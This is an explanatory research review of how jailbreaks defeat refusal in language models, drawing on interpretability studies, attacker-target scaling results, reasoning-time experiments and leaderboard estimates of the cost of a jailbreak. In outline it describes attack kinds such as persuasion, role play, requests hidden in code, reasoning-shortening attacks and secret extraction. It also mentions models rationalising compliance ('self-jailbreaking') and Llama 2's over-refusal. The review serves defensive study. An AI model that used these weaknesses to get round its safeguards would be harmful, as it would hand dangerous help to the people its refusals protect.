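In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting a model's average activations over harmless instructions from its average over harmful ones, at the last token of the prompt. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Other researchers often assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness, because it came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

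Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal show up most clearly at different points in the prompt. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's message, and these tokens seem to help trigger refusals. Without them, the share of harmful instructions refused fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B.

Zhao and colleagues therefore did the same subtraction at the last token of the user's message to get the harmfulness direction. For the refusal direction, they used the last formatting token and subtracted the average over accepted instructions from the average over refused ones.

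To measure the harm signal in a new prompt, they compared its activations with the two averages behind the harmfulness direction:

harm signal = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀),

where h is the activations at the last token of the message, m₁ is the harmful average, m₀ is the harmless average, and cos is cosine similarity. If h has a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.4 to the harmless one, the signal is 0.3. A positive value means that the prompt is closer to the harmful prompts. They averaged this over all layers, and measured the refusal signal in the same way at the last formatting token.

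When the models accepted a harmful instruction, their activations at the end of the message were mostly still closer to those for harmful instructions, but by the last formatting token they were closer to those for accepted harmless ones. Harmless instructions that the models wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the message therefore mainly track whether the request is harmful, while those at the last formatting token mainly track whether the model will refuse.

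### A test that pulls the two apart

Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless instructions made Llama 3 8B refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Since both directions caused refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two directions would have opposite effects.

After each instruction, the researchers asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" is also a typical way to refuse. A direction representing harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while one representing refusal should push it towards "No".

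The results matched this prediction. Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 7B start answering "Certainly" about harmless instructions, while adding the refusal direction generally left its answer as "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences a model's answer when someone asks it to judge harm, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on the same signal. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, so a harm signal isn't always enough to trigger a refusal.

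A single harmfulness direction may also miss some kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A weak signal could therefore mean that the model represents a particular harm differently, not that it failed to recognise it.

### Results by kind of jailbreak

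Zhao and colleagues classified a prompt as harmful if its harm signal was positive. The table shows how often this method correctly classified harmful requests that the model had answered. "Templates" are ready-made prompts into which an attacker inserts a request.

| Model | Optimised strings | Persuasion | Templates | No jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
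| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The harm signal almost always remained when the jailbreak used an optimised string, which leaves the original request in the prompt in plain language. It remained much less often when the jailbreak used persuasion. With templates, it always remained in the two Llama models but in only about half of the cases in Qwen2.

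The high figures would be more convincing alongside results for harmless requests in the same jailbreaks. A template full of talk about breaking rules might look harmful to the model whatever request it contains. The signal would then be positive even if the model had missed the harm in the request itself.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals at the end of successful jailbreak prompts, testing one jailbreak from each of three categories. The table shows the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, and the patterns in Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

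| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role play | Strong | Weak |
| Rewriting by a second model | Weak | Strong |
| Request hidden in computer code | Weak | Weak |

The role-play result fits either a failure in the refusal step or competing objectives, because the model's activations indicate harm but not refusal. The code jailbreak's prompts produced activations close to those of harmless prompts on both measures, which fits a failure to recognise the harm.

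Rewriting is the puzzling case, because the model complied despite a strong refusal signal. A high reading on the refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. This may be partly because some models start to refuse and then answer anyway.

These patterns depend on which layer researchers measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12, so researchers couldn't have distinguished recognition from refusal there. The directions separate only in the later layers. Chua and colleagues' main comparison uses layer 27 of 32, although they found the same patterns in other layers where the directions separate.

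### Recognition that comes during the answer

A model that misses the harm in a prompt may still recognise it in its own answer. Chua and colleagues computed new harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. In successful role-play and rewriting jailbreaks, both signals were strong by that point and were similar to those in ordinary harmful answers. In the code jailbreak, they were weaker but clearly different from those in harmless answers.

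This is probably because an answer often states openly what the prompt disguised. In terms of the worked example, this lowers the capability needed to recognise the harm (threshold r). A model could therefore have too little capability to recognise the harm in the prompt but enough to recognise it a few sentences into the answer. Mismatched generalisation predicts the same change, because the answer is written in a more familiar form than the prompt.

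Neither account explains why the model keeps answering once it has recognised the harm. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signals arrive too late to redirect an answer already under way. If so, a failure to recognise the harm explains little of the continued compliance. Developers may have trained the model to refuse at the start of an answer but rarely to stop in the middle of one.

### How much do jailbreaks weaken the harm signal?

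Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks usually weaken the harm signal. They tested 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, mainly on four older open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, so the direction is less likely to just track alarming words.

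In most of the models, the activations at the end of a successful jailbreak prompt were less similar to this direction than those at the end of the plain request. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, because a signal can fall a long way and still be on the harmful side. Ball and colleagues measured how far it fell, while Zhao and colleagues checked which side it was on.

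Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak weakened the harm signal and how often it succeeded, which suggests that the weaker signal is not the main cause of success. A jailbreak that asks for a poem caused one of the largest drops, but it succeeded on only 33% of the requests to Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play jailbreak caused a smaller drop and succeeded about 96% of the time.

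The comparison has a weakness because Ball and colleagues averaged the signal over successful attempts only. Comparing successful and failed attempts with the same jailbreak would be more informative, since the surrounding text is the same. If the jailbreak succeeds because the model fails to recognise the harm, the signal should be stronger in the failed attempts.

Ball and colleagues also ran a causal test. For each kind of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it made to the activations, which they call a jailbreak vector. Subtracting the vector for one kind of jailbreak usually stopped other kinds as well, so different jailbreaks seem to share part of their mechanism. They then removed the harmfulness component from each vector and repeated the subtraction. The table shows how many previously successful jailbreaks still worked after each subtraction.

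| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

A random vector stopped some jailbreaks just by adding noise, so it is the baseline. Relative to it, removing the harmfulness component eliminated about 70% of the effect in the two Vicuna models and Llama 2 13B, about half in Qwen1.5 14B, and almost none in MPT 7B. The Llama 2 result is based on only 37 examples.

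The weakened harm signal therefore seems to contribute to jailbreaks in most of these models, but something else contributes too. Ball and colleagues suggest that mismatched generalisation may prevent a model from refusing even when it recognises the harm, or that its training to follow instructions may override refusal.

In Qwen1.5 14B, subtracting jailbreak vectors restored nearly all the refusals but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by up to 16 points. That refusals returned while the score fell counts against a general loss of capability as the cause of successful jailbreaks. The evidence is limited because the subtraction may have made the model more inclined to refuse in general, and some of the lost points could be refusals of exam questions.

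### Harm signal or refusal signal?

Some of the evidence that jailbreaks stop a model from recognising harm may instead be evidence about refusal. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including the one by Ball and colleagues, measured activations at the very end of the prompt, where refusal is the dominant signal. The activations for a jailbreak prompt might resemble those for a harmless prompt there only because the model is about to answer both.

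Aware of this risk, Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with averages over all prompt tokens. They reached similar conclusions, but the drop in the harm signal was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. So refusal may account for some of the original drop, though probably not all of it.

The same problem affects *JailbreakScope*, which concludes that jailbreaks succeed by distorting a model's perception of harm. He, Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in five Llama and Vicuna models, then applied the probes to seven kinds of jailbreak. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe. They continued to classify some jailbreaks as safe through all the later layers, but classified others as harmful by the end.

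He and colleagues placed their probes at the last token of the prompt. When they translated the probes' directions into words, the "safe" end corresponded to words such as "Sure" and the "harmful" end to words such as "cannot" and "Sorry" for two of the three kinds of probe. These words express agreement and refusal, whereas one would expect words for danger or crime if the probes mainly tracked harm. Readings from early layers also need caution because the probes in Llama 2 7B reached about 99% accuracy only from around layer 10.

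He and colleagues tested the same rewriting jailbreak as Chua and colleagues, so their results can be checked against each other. He and colleagues' probes classified the jailbreak's prompts as harmful in the final layers of Llama 2 7B, while Chua and colleagues found a weak harm signal and a strong refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B. The results agree if He and colleagues' probes were detecting refusal rather than harm, although the difference between the models could also explain some of the discrepancy.

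### Refusing and agreeing at the same time

He and colleagues also traced refusals to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In Llama 2 7B, one head contributed most to refusing and another to agreeing. The table shows how active these heads were under four of the jailbreaks, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal activity on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head's normal activity on plain harmless ones.

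| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised string | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Role play in nested stories | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Templates found by automated search | 0.28 | 0.07 |

He et al. conclude that every jailbreak suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. But in this model, the optimised string and the rewriting method left the refusal head fully active and also activated the agreement head. This looks very much like competing objectives. The nested stories left the refusal head almost inactive, as one would expect if either the model had missed the harm or the refusal step had failed.

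Some answers also began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. When He and colleagues followed one such answer token by token, the refusal head was active at first, but its activity then faded. The model must have detected something wrong with the prompt, so a failure to recognise the harm can't fully explain these cases.

Across the five models, prompts that the probes scored as safer also tended to shift the heads further towards agreement, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because He and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on words derived from the probes.

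Different jailbreaks seem to work in different ways inside the model. He and colleagues summarise earlier research in which jailbreaks shared a shift in activations, but each kind also produced its own patterns, which a single direction couldn't capture. A probe that works on one kind of jailbreak may therefore fail on another, and that failure doesn't prove the model has lost the information that the request is harmful.

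### Can early layers tell a jailbreak from a harmless prompt?

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, concluded that jailbreaks are unlikely to stop a model from recognising harm in its early layers, almost the opposite of He and colleagues' conclusion. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort prompts into three groups: normal, openly harmful and jailbreak. Before the first layer, the classifiers were about 33% accurate, no better than guessing. By the sixth layer, they were at least 97% accurate in all ten models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

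The two studies used some of the same jailbreaks and models, and both took measurements at the last token of the prompt. They differ mainly in the categories their classifiers used. The probes in He et al. classified every jailbreak prompt as either harmful or safe, while Zhou et al. gave jailbreaks a separate category. Jailbreak prompts could easily be distinct from both plain harmful and plain safe prompts and still lie closer to the safe ones.

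Finding that jailbreaks form a separate group doesn't show that the model recognises the harm. Jailbreak prompts are often long, oddly formatted or full of nonsense text, and a classifier could identify them by those features alone. Zhou and colleagues would have needed to test harmless requests in the same jailbreaks to rule this out.

Zhou and colleagues' results for the middle layers are more informative about the refusal step. When they translated the activations into words, openly harmful prompts produced negative words such as "sorry", and normal prompts produced positive ones. Jailbreaks disrupted this pattern, sometimes producing mostly positive words. Models that produced the negative words more consistently on plain harmful prompts were also harder to jailbreak, with a correlation of −0.81 across seven models. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that jailbreaks break the link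 between recognising harm and preparing to refuse.

### Models that comply without a jailbreak prompt

Changes to a model's weights can also remove its refusals. In these cases no difficult prompt is taking up the model's capacity, so they show whether a model can comply with a request while still recognising that it is harmful.

A model's recognition of harm can be almost completely separate from its refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal for those requests barely changed. The looped models behaved similarly at low depth, where they still recognised harm after they had stopped refusing.

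*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that three different methods had made compliant with nearly all harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to judge whether a request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much harmful guidance it sought.

| How the model lost its refusals | Judgement of harmful requests |
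| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | About the same as the original model |
| Training on harmful answers | Collapsed in both models |
| Removal of the refusal direction | Near the original in Llama, partly degraded in Qwen |

The models trained with reinforcement learning stated that a request was harmful and should be refused, yet complied when given the same request directly. This is clear evidence that a model can comply with a harmful request without losing its ability to recognise the harm.

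The collapse after training on harmful answers appears to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result, since they also trained models to comply. However, the two studies used different models and training data, and Zhao and colleagues measured activations, whereas Kabir and Tiganj recorded what the models wrote. A model trained to comply with any harmful request might stop describing requests as harmful even though its activations still differ between harmful and harmless ones.

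*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the 2026 study that removes some of a model's weights, also separates a model's ability to produce harmful content from its ability to detect it. However, the study's detection scores can understate how well a model detects harmful content.

A model's own reasoning can also lead it to comply with a harmful request. Researchers call this self-jailbreaking when it happens without a jailbreak prompt. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in written reasoning, classifies one form of it as intent rationalisation. The model assumes a charitable explanation of who is asking and why, then treats it as permission to comply. For instance, it might conclude that the user is probably a researcher without any evidence in the prompt.

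*HarmThoughts* describes this as reasoning backwards from a decision to comply. If that is right, the model has detected that the request needs an excuse, so it can still recognise the harm. The description is hard to verify from the text alone, because a model that misjudged the user's purpose could write the same sentence, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer.

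### Overloaded or misled?

A weak harm signal supports the reduced-capability explanation only if the prompt has made the model less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just misled it.

Harmless requests in the same jailbreak would help here. Suppose that a probe gives plain harmful requests an average score of +4 and plain harmless ones −4, and labels everything above 0 as harmful. Inside a jailbreak, harmful requests score −1, so the probe labels them harmless. There are at least two possibilities:

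- Harmless requests in the same jailbreak score −9. The jailbreak has lowered all the scores by 5 points, but the gap between the two groups is still 8 points. If the scores are no more spread out than before, the activations separate the groups as well as ever.
- Harmless requests in the same jailbreak also score −1. The gap has vanished, and this probe can no longer separate the groups.

Only the second result would suggest that the model no longer recognises the harm, and even then the reason could be that a disguise removed every clue to it. The main comparisons by Zhao, Ball, Chua, He and their colleagues set jailbroken harmful requests against plain prompts, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

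The evidence suggests that persuasive prompts work by misleading the model, since they are ordinary prose, which is not hard to process. Zhao and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 8B on the persuasion prompts that had succeeded against each model. It caught none of those that worked on Llama 2, 6.8% of those that worked on Llama 3 and 17.8% of those that worked on Qwen2. The chat models' own harm signals caught between 41.6% and 75.0%.

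A guard model doesn't have to write an answer, so no other task competes for its capacity. Its failure therefore suggests that the prompts themselves were hard to classify. This is the case in the worked example where a disguise alone raises r above the model's normal capability. Persuasive rewriting may also have made some requests less clearly harmful, in which case the guard's classification was partly right.

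Chua and colleagues' result for rewriting also looks more like a firm classification of the request as harmless than a sign of overload. Harmless prompts had a harm signal near zero, but rewriting pushed the signal for harmful requests clearly below zero. An overloaded model should produce a weak or noisy signal instead.

Overload is a more plausible explanation for requests hidden in code, since the model has to decode the request before it can judge whether it is harmful. Both signals were weak in Chua and colleagues' test, as overload would predict. But code is also an unusual form for a harmful request, so mismatched generalisation could explain the weak signals too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the code gradually harder to decode. The harm signal should fade as decoding gets harder if overload is the cause, but should be weak even when the code is trivial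 to decode if the cause is unfamiliarity.

### Does the model use the signal that a probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, Zhou and colleagues' classifiers separated harmful from normal prompts with more than 95% accuracy in base models, which had learned the distinction from pretraining text but had not had the safety training that teaches refusal. In their paper, He and colleagues give the same warning about their own probes.

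The choice of signal also matters, as it did with Prosvirnin and colleagues' word count. A persistent signal is good evidence that the model still recognises the harm only if it tracks harm itself and harmless prompts with similar wording don't produce it.

Chua and colleagues tried to make models use the signal. Their method, HARC, trains a model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions become active together on harmful requests, both in the prompt and in the answer. After this training, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded on average about 4.7 times less often in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. General capability stayed about the same, and the models refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

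The trained models had the same number of layers as the originals and faced the same kinds of jailbreak, so they had no extra capacity for safety classification. Their improvement suggests that the original models had enough capability to refuse many of these prompts but had not learned to use it. However, the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the link between the two directions may explain only part of the improvement.

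## Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

More capable models are usually harder to jailbreak, but safety training and added guard models seem to account for most of the difference. Without safety training, a larger model isn't reliably more resistant than a smaller one. More time to reason protects a model against some attacks, but hardly helps when an attacker can keep rewording the request.

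If the reduced-capability explanation is right, a given jailbreak should stop working once a model has enough capability to spare, and letting a model reason for longer should restore its refusals.

### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak each other. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets. Safety-trained models usually refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first trained 22 models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals.

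The attack methods imitate human testers, who reword a request, argue for it or build up to it over several messages. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and succeeded on a request if any attempt worked. A separate model judged the answers.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. They converted each accuracy p into

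logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is then

δ = logit(attacker's accuracy) − logit(target's accuracy),

which is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. For each target, they fitted the line

logit(success rate) = kδ + b,

where k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median trend across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table shows what this formula predicts for an attacker that scores 62%, about the score of the strongest attacker in the study.

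| Target's accuracy | Capability gap (δ) | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The researchers also compared each target's capability with the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. After they left out four models that didn't fit, the fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83). A curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models came close to predicting the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI.

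The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered about 500 pairs and two attack methods. It called the relation a law, while the later version calls it a trend, which fits better given the four exceptions.

### Does the gap support the explanation?

The formula has the form the reduced-capability explanation suggests. In the worked example, a jailbreak stops a model from recognising harm when it adds more load than the model's spare capability can handle. If stronger attackers write prompts that add more load, success should depend on the difference in capability between the attacker and the target.

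But a more capable attacker may also be better at misleading its target. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, and less strongly with those in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. They stress that the correlation doesn't establish this, but it is more consistent with attackers misleading their targets than with overloading them.

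The explanation also predicts that jailbreaks should fail on very weak models, because they can't give useful answers. The fitted curve doesn't dip for these models, perhaps because some of the requests take little skill to fulfil. But Panfilov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Huang, Li and Tang that found failures at both ends of the capability range, because the strongest models refused more consistently and the weakest often couldn't produce the harmful content.

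The four exceptions are three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They resisted attacks much better than their capability would predict, even when the attacker was far more capable. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Llama 2 is known for over-refusal, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it on its mistakes. Later Llama models follow the general trend. A model evidently doesn't need much capability to resist these attacks if its developers accept some over-refusal.

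### Larger models without safety training

If spare capability alone protected a model, larger models should resist attacks better even without safety training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 paper from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training data and procedure. Larger models tended to be more resistant, but the effect was weak and noisy. Random differences in training could affect resistance more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

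The full study, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, extended the tests to Pythia models with about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as spotting spam, and the attacks added a short string of text to make the model choose the wrong label. The results for Pythia under an optimised string depended on the task:

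- On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters was easier to attack.
- On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Even the smallest model identified 98% of ordinary spam examples correctly, so it had enough capability for the task before the attack. But these classifiers don't have to write an answer, so the tests can't show what happens when answering and safety classification compete for capacity.

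The result was much clearer for the safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5. When Howe and colleagues attacked them with harmful requests, resistance rose steadily with size. If anything, the comparison favored the small models, because it tested each model only on requests that the model had refused before the attack. At least one small model refused only about 56% of the requests, so its tests excluded the rest, which it had failed to refuse even without an attack.

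Howe and colleagues think size helped because larger models learn more from each safety example. In their adversarial training experiments, larger models needed fewer examples to become resistant, though the training took more computation. In FAR.AI's 2024 tests, training against random strings also protected models against optimised strings, but only if the models were large enough.

Here, capability helps a model learn a more general defence during training, whereas the reduced-capability explanation says that a model needs spare capability while it processes the prompt. A larger model could therefore resist a jailbreak better than a smaller one even if the prompt does not overload the smaller model.

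*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacks on the larger models took more computation, but those models weren't correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit of size depended on the kind of attack.

### More time to reason

Changing how long a model reasons is a better test of spare capability, because the weights and the safety training stay the same. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. The table shows what happened as the models reasoned for longer.

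| Task | Effect of more reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Maths problems with planted text asking for a wrong answer | Attack success generally fell towards zero |
| Web pages with planted instructions | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Clear-cut rules about the model's behaviour | Resistance improved |
| Harmful requests in 35 known jailbreaks | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests that another AI model could reword freely | Little sign of improvement |
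| Harmful requests in the past tense, with many examples | No clear improvement |

More reasoning helped most when the model had an unambiguous rule to apply. It didn't help when the attacker could reword the request, and Zaremba and colleagues think this was partly a measurement problem. The attacking model usually began by removing the harmful purpose from the request. The reworded question often had a legitimate, general answer, but the grader compared that answer with the original harmful request. In such cases the model may have correctly classified the prompt it received.

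One of the maths attacks, which planted an instruction to multiply the answer by seven, worked best when the model reasoned a moderate amount. With very little reasoning, the model failed to follow the instruction. With somewhat more, it often followed it, and with more still, it ignored the instruction and answered correctly. This comes close to directly demonstrating, within a single model, the pattern in the worked example, where a jailbreak works only on models of middling capability. However, ignoring a planted instruction is an artificial substitute for refusing a harmful request.

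Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
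| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The last row more closely matches the first prediction, because the prompts stayed fixed while the model's reasoning changed. About half as many prompts worked at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Part of that drop may come from the choice of prompts, since level 5 was tested only on prompts that had worked with less reasoning, while level 1 was tested on prompts that had worked with more. However, 60 of the 80 prompts were the same for both levels. Most of the improvement came by level 3, and about a fifth of the prompts still worked after that, so more reasoning seems to have fixed some failures but not others.

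### Do jailbreaks make a model reason less?

A jailbreak could lower a reasoning model's effective capability by making it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found that most of their attacks hardly changed the amount of reasoning and some increased it, so most of the attacks didn't work this way.

Researchers designed one attack to make the model think less, and it was more successful than a similar attack without that aim, especially against o1-mini. This is good evidence that reducing a model's reasoning can be an effective way to attack it. Developers can easily detect this kind of attack by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

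At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% for that level than when it was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this by giving it a distracting task. That would leave less of its reasoning for safety, consistent with the reduced-capability explanation. But a difficult prompt could also cause the long reasoning and the failure independently.

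### Limits and reversals

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the reasoning experiments on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. More reasoning helped models ignore instructions planted in a document. The share QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. More reasoning also helped models avoid revealing a secret contained in their instructions, and QwQ-32B's success rate rose from about 60% to 80%.

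Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whether it had 100 tokens for reasoning or 16,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that many harmful requests are ambiguous, so reasoning can't settle what the model should do. Another possible reason is that openly harmful requests take so little capability to recognise that longer reasoning doesn't help.

Extra reasoning did restore refusals in gpt-oss when Fu and colleagues split harmful requests into pieces. The two results are consistent if reasoning helps mainly when the model has to infer the harm. That would support the reduced-capability explanation for disguised requests but not for undisguised ones.

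Wu and colleagues also found a reversal when attackers can read the model's reasoning. Each additional token is another chance for the model to write something harmful or reveal a secret. If every token carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per token (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, as the reasoning on harmful requests grew longer, its safety scores fell by 20–40%. Hiding the reasoning therefore matters more as it gets longer. The final answer can still be a refusal, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to refuse.

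Reasoning also has limited value if the model can't properly interpret its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that attacks with altered images still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, down from 46%. In their own tests, models with little training on altered images gained little or nothing from a warning in the prompt or from additional reasoning. Models with more of this training gained much more, and model size didn't explain the difference.

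In one experiment, McDonald and colleagues changed only the part of a model that processes images. The model, InternVL 3.5, combines this part with gpt-oss-20b, and at first it gained little from more reasoning. After they trained the image component to cope with altered images, more reasoning made the model significantly more resistant. They conclude that reasoning helps more when training has covered the elements of an attack. This resembles mismatched generalisation and suggests that extra reasoning can't make up for every gap in training. However, the attacks mainly tried to produce wrong descriptions or labels, so the results may not carry over to written jailbreaks.

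### Greater capability opens new routes

Jailbreaks other than ciphers can also work better on more capable models. Howe and colleagues cite evidence that prompts with many examples often do. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) found that among 30 open models, those that judged harm more accurately were more vulnerable to an attack that exploits this judgement (a correlation of 0.80). Improving harm recognition may therefore not always make a model safer.

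The choice of attack may explain why researchers cite the same 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues for opposite findings. Panfilov and colleagues cite it as showing that human-like jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable models, while Zaremba and colleagues cite it as showing that models pretrained with more compute are less resistant on jailbreak benchmarks. If stronger models resist some kinds of attack better and others worse, a single resistance score can hide both trends.

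### How hard are current systems to jailbreak?

Skilled attackers need much longer to jailbreak the best-protected systems than they did a few years ago. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets harmful help across many requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack, and the second took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

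Davies attributes most of the improvement to investment in safeguards. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, more capable models were slightly more resistant, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097), compared with 83% in the study by Panfilov and colleagues. Their targets ranged from very small models to leading ones, which makes any effect of capability easier to see, and they left out the four models that fitted worst. Human competitors can also invent new attacks, while the attacking models in their study followed four set methods.

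Comparing topics within one model is even more informative, because the model's general capability stays the same. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General capability can't easily explain this 30-fold difference. Developers had put much more work into protecting against biological misuse.

In July 2026, FAR.AI found equally large differences between leading systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a prompt that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

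| System | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks |

The estimates assume an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could find many more jailbreaks. The estimates also apply to whole systems, which can include refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning, so a high cost doesn't show that the model itself is good at refusing. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

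None of these figures separates the model's own improvement from that of its guard models. A developer would have to run the same attacks with the guards on and off to tell the two apart. If most of the resistance disappeared with the guards off, the figures would be weak evidence of how much capability the main model needs to refuse. Guards can be much smaller than the models they protect, so a system can become far more resistant with very little extra capability.

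The published summary of Davies's talk describes open models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of guards either, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training as well as run it without guards.

### Separating capability from safety training

Newer models are generally both more capable and more heavily safety-trained, so comparing them with older ones can't show which change made them harder to jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak has these success rates against four versions of a model (the numbers are invented).

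| | Light safety training | Heavy safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less capable | 60% | 25% |
| More capable | 55% | 10% |

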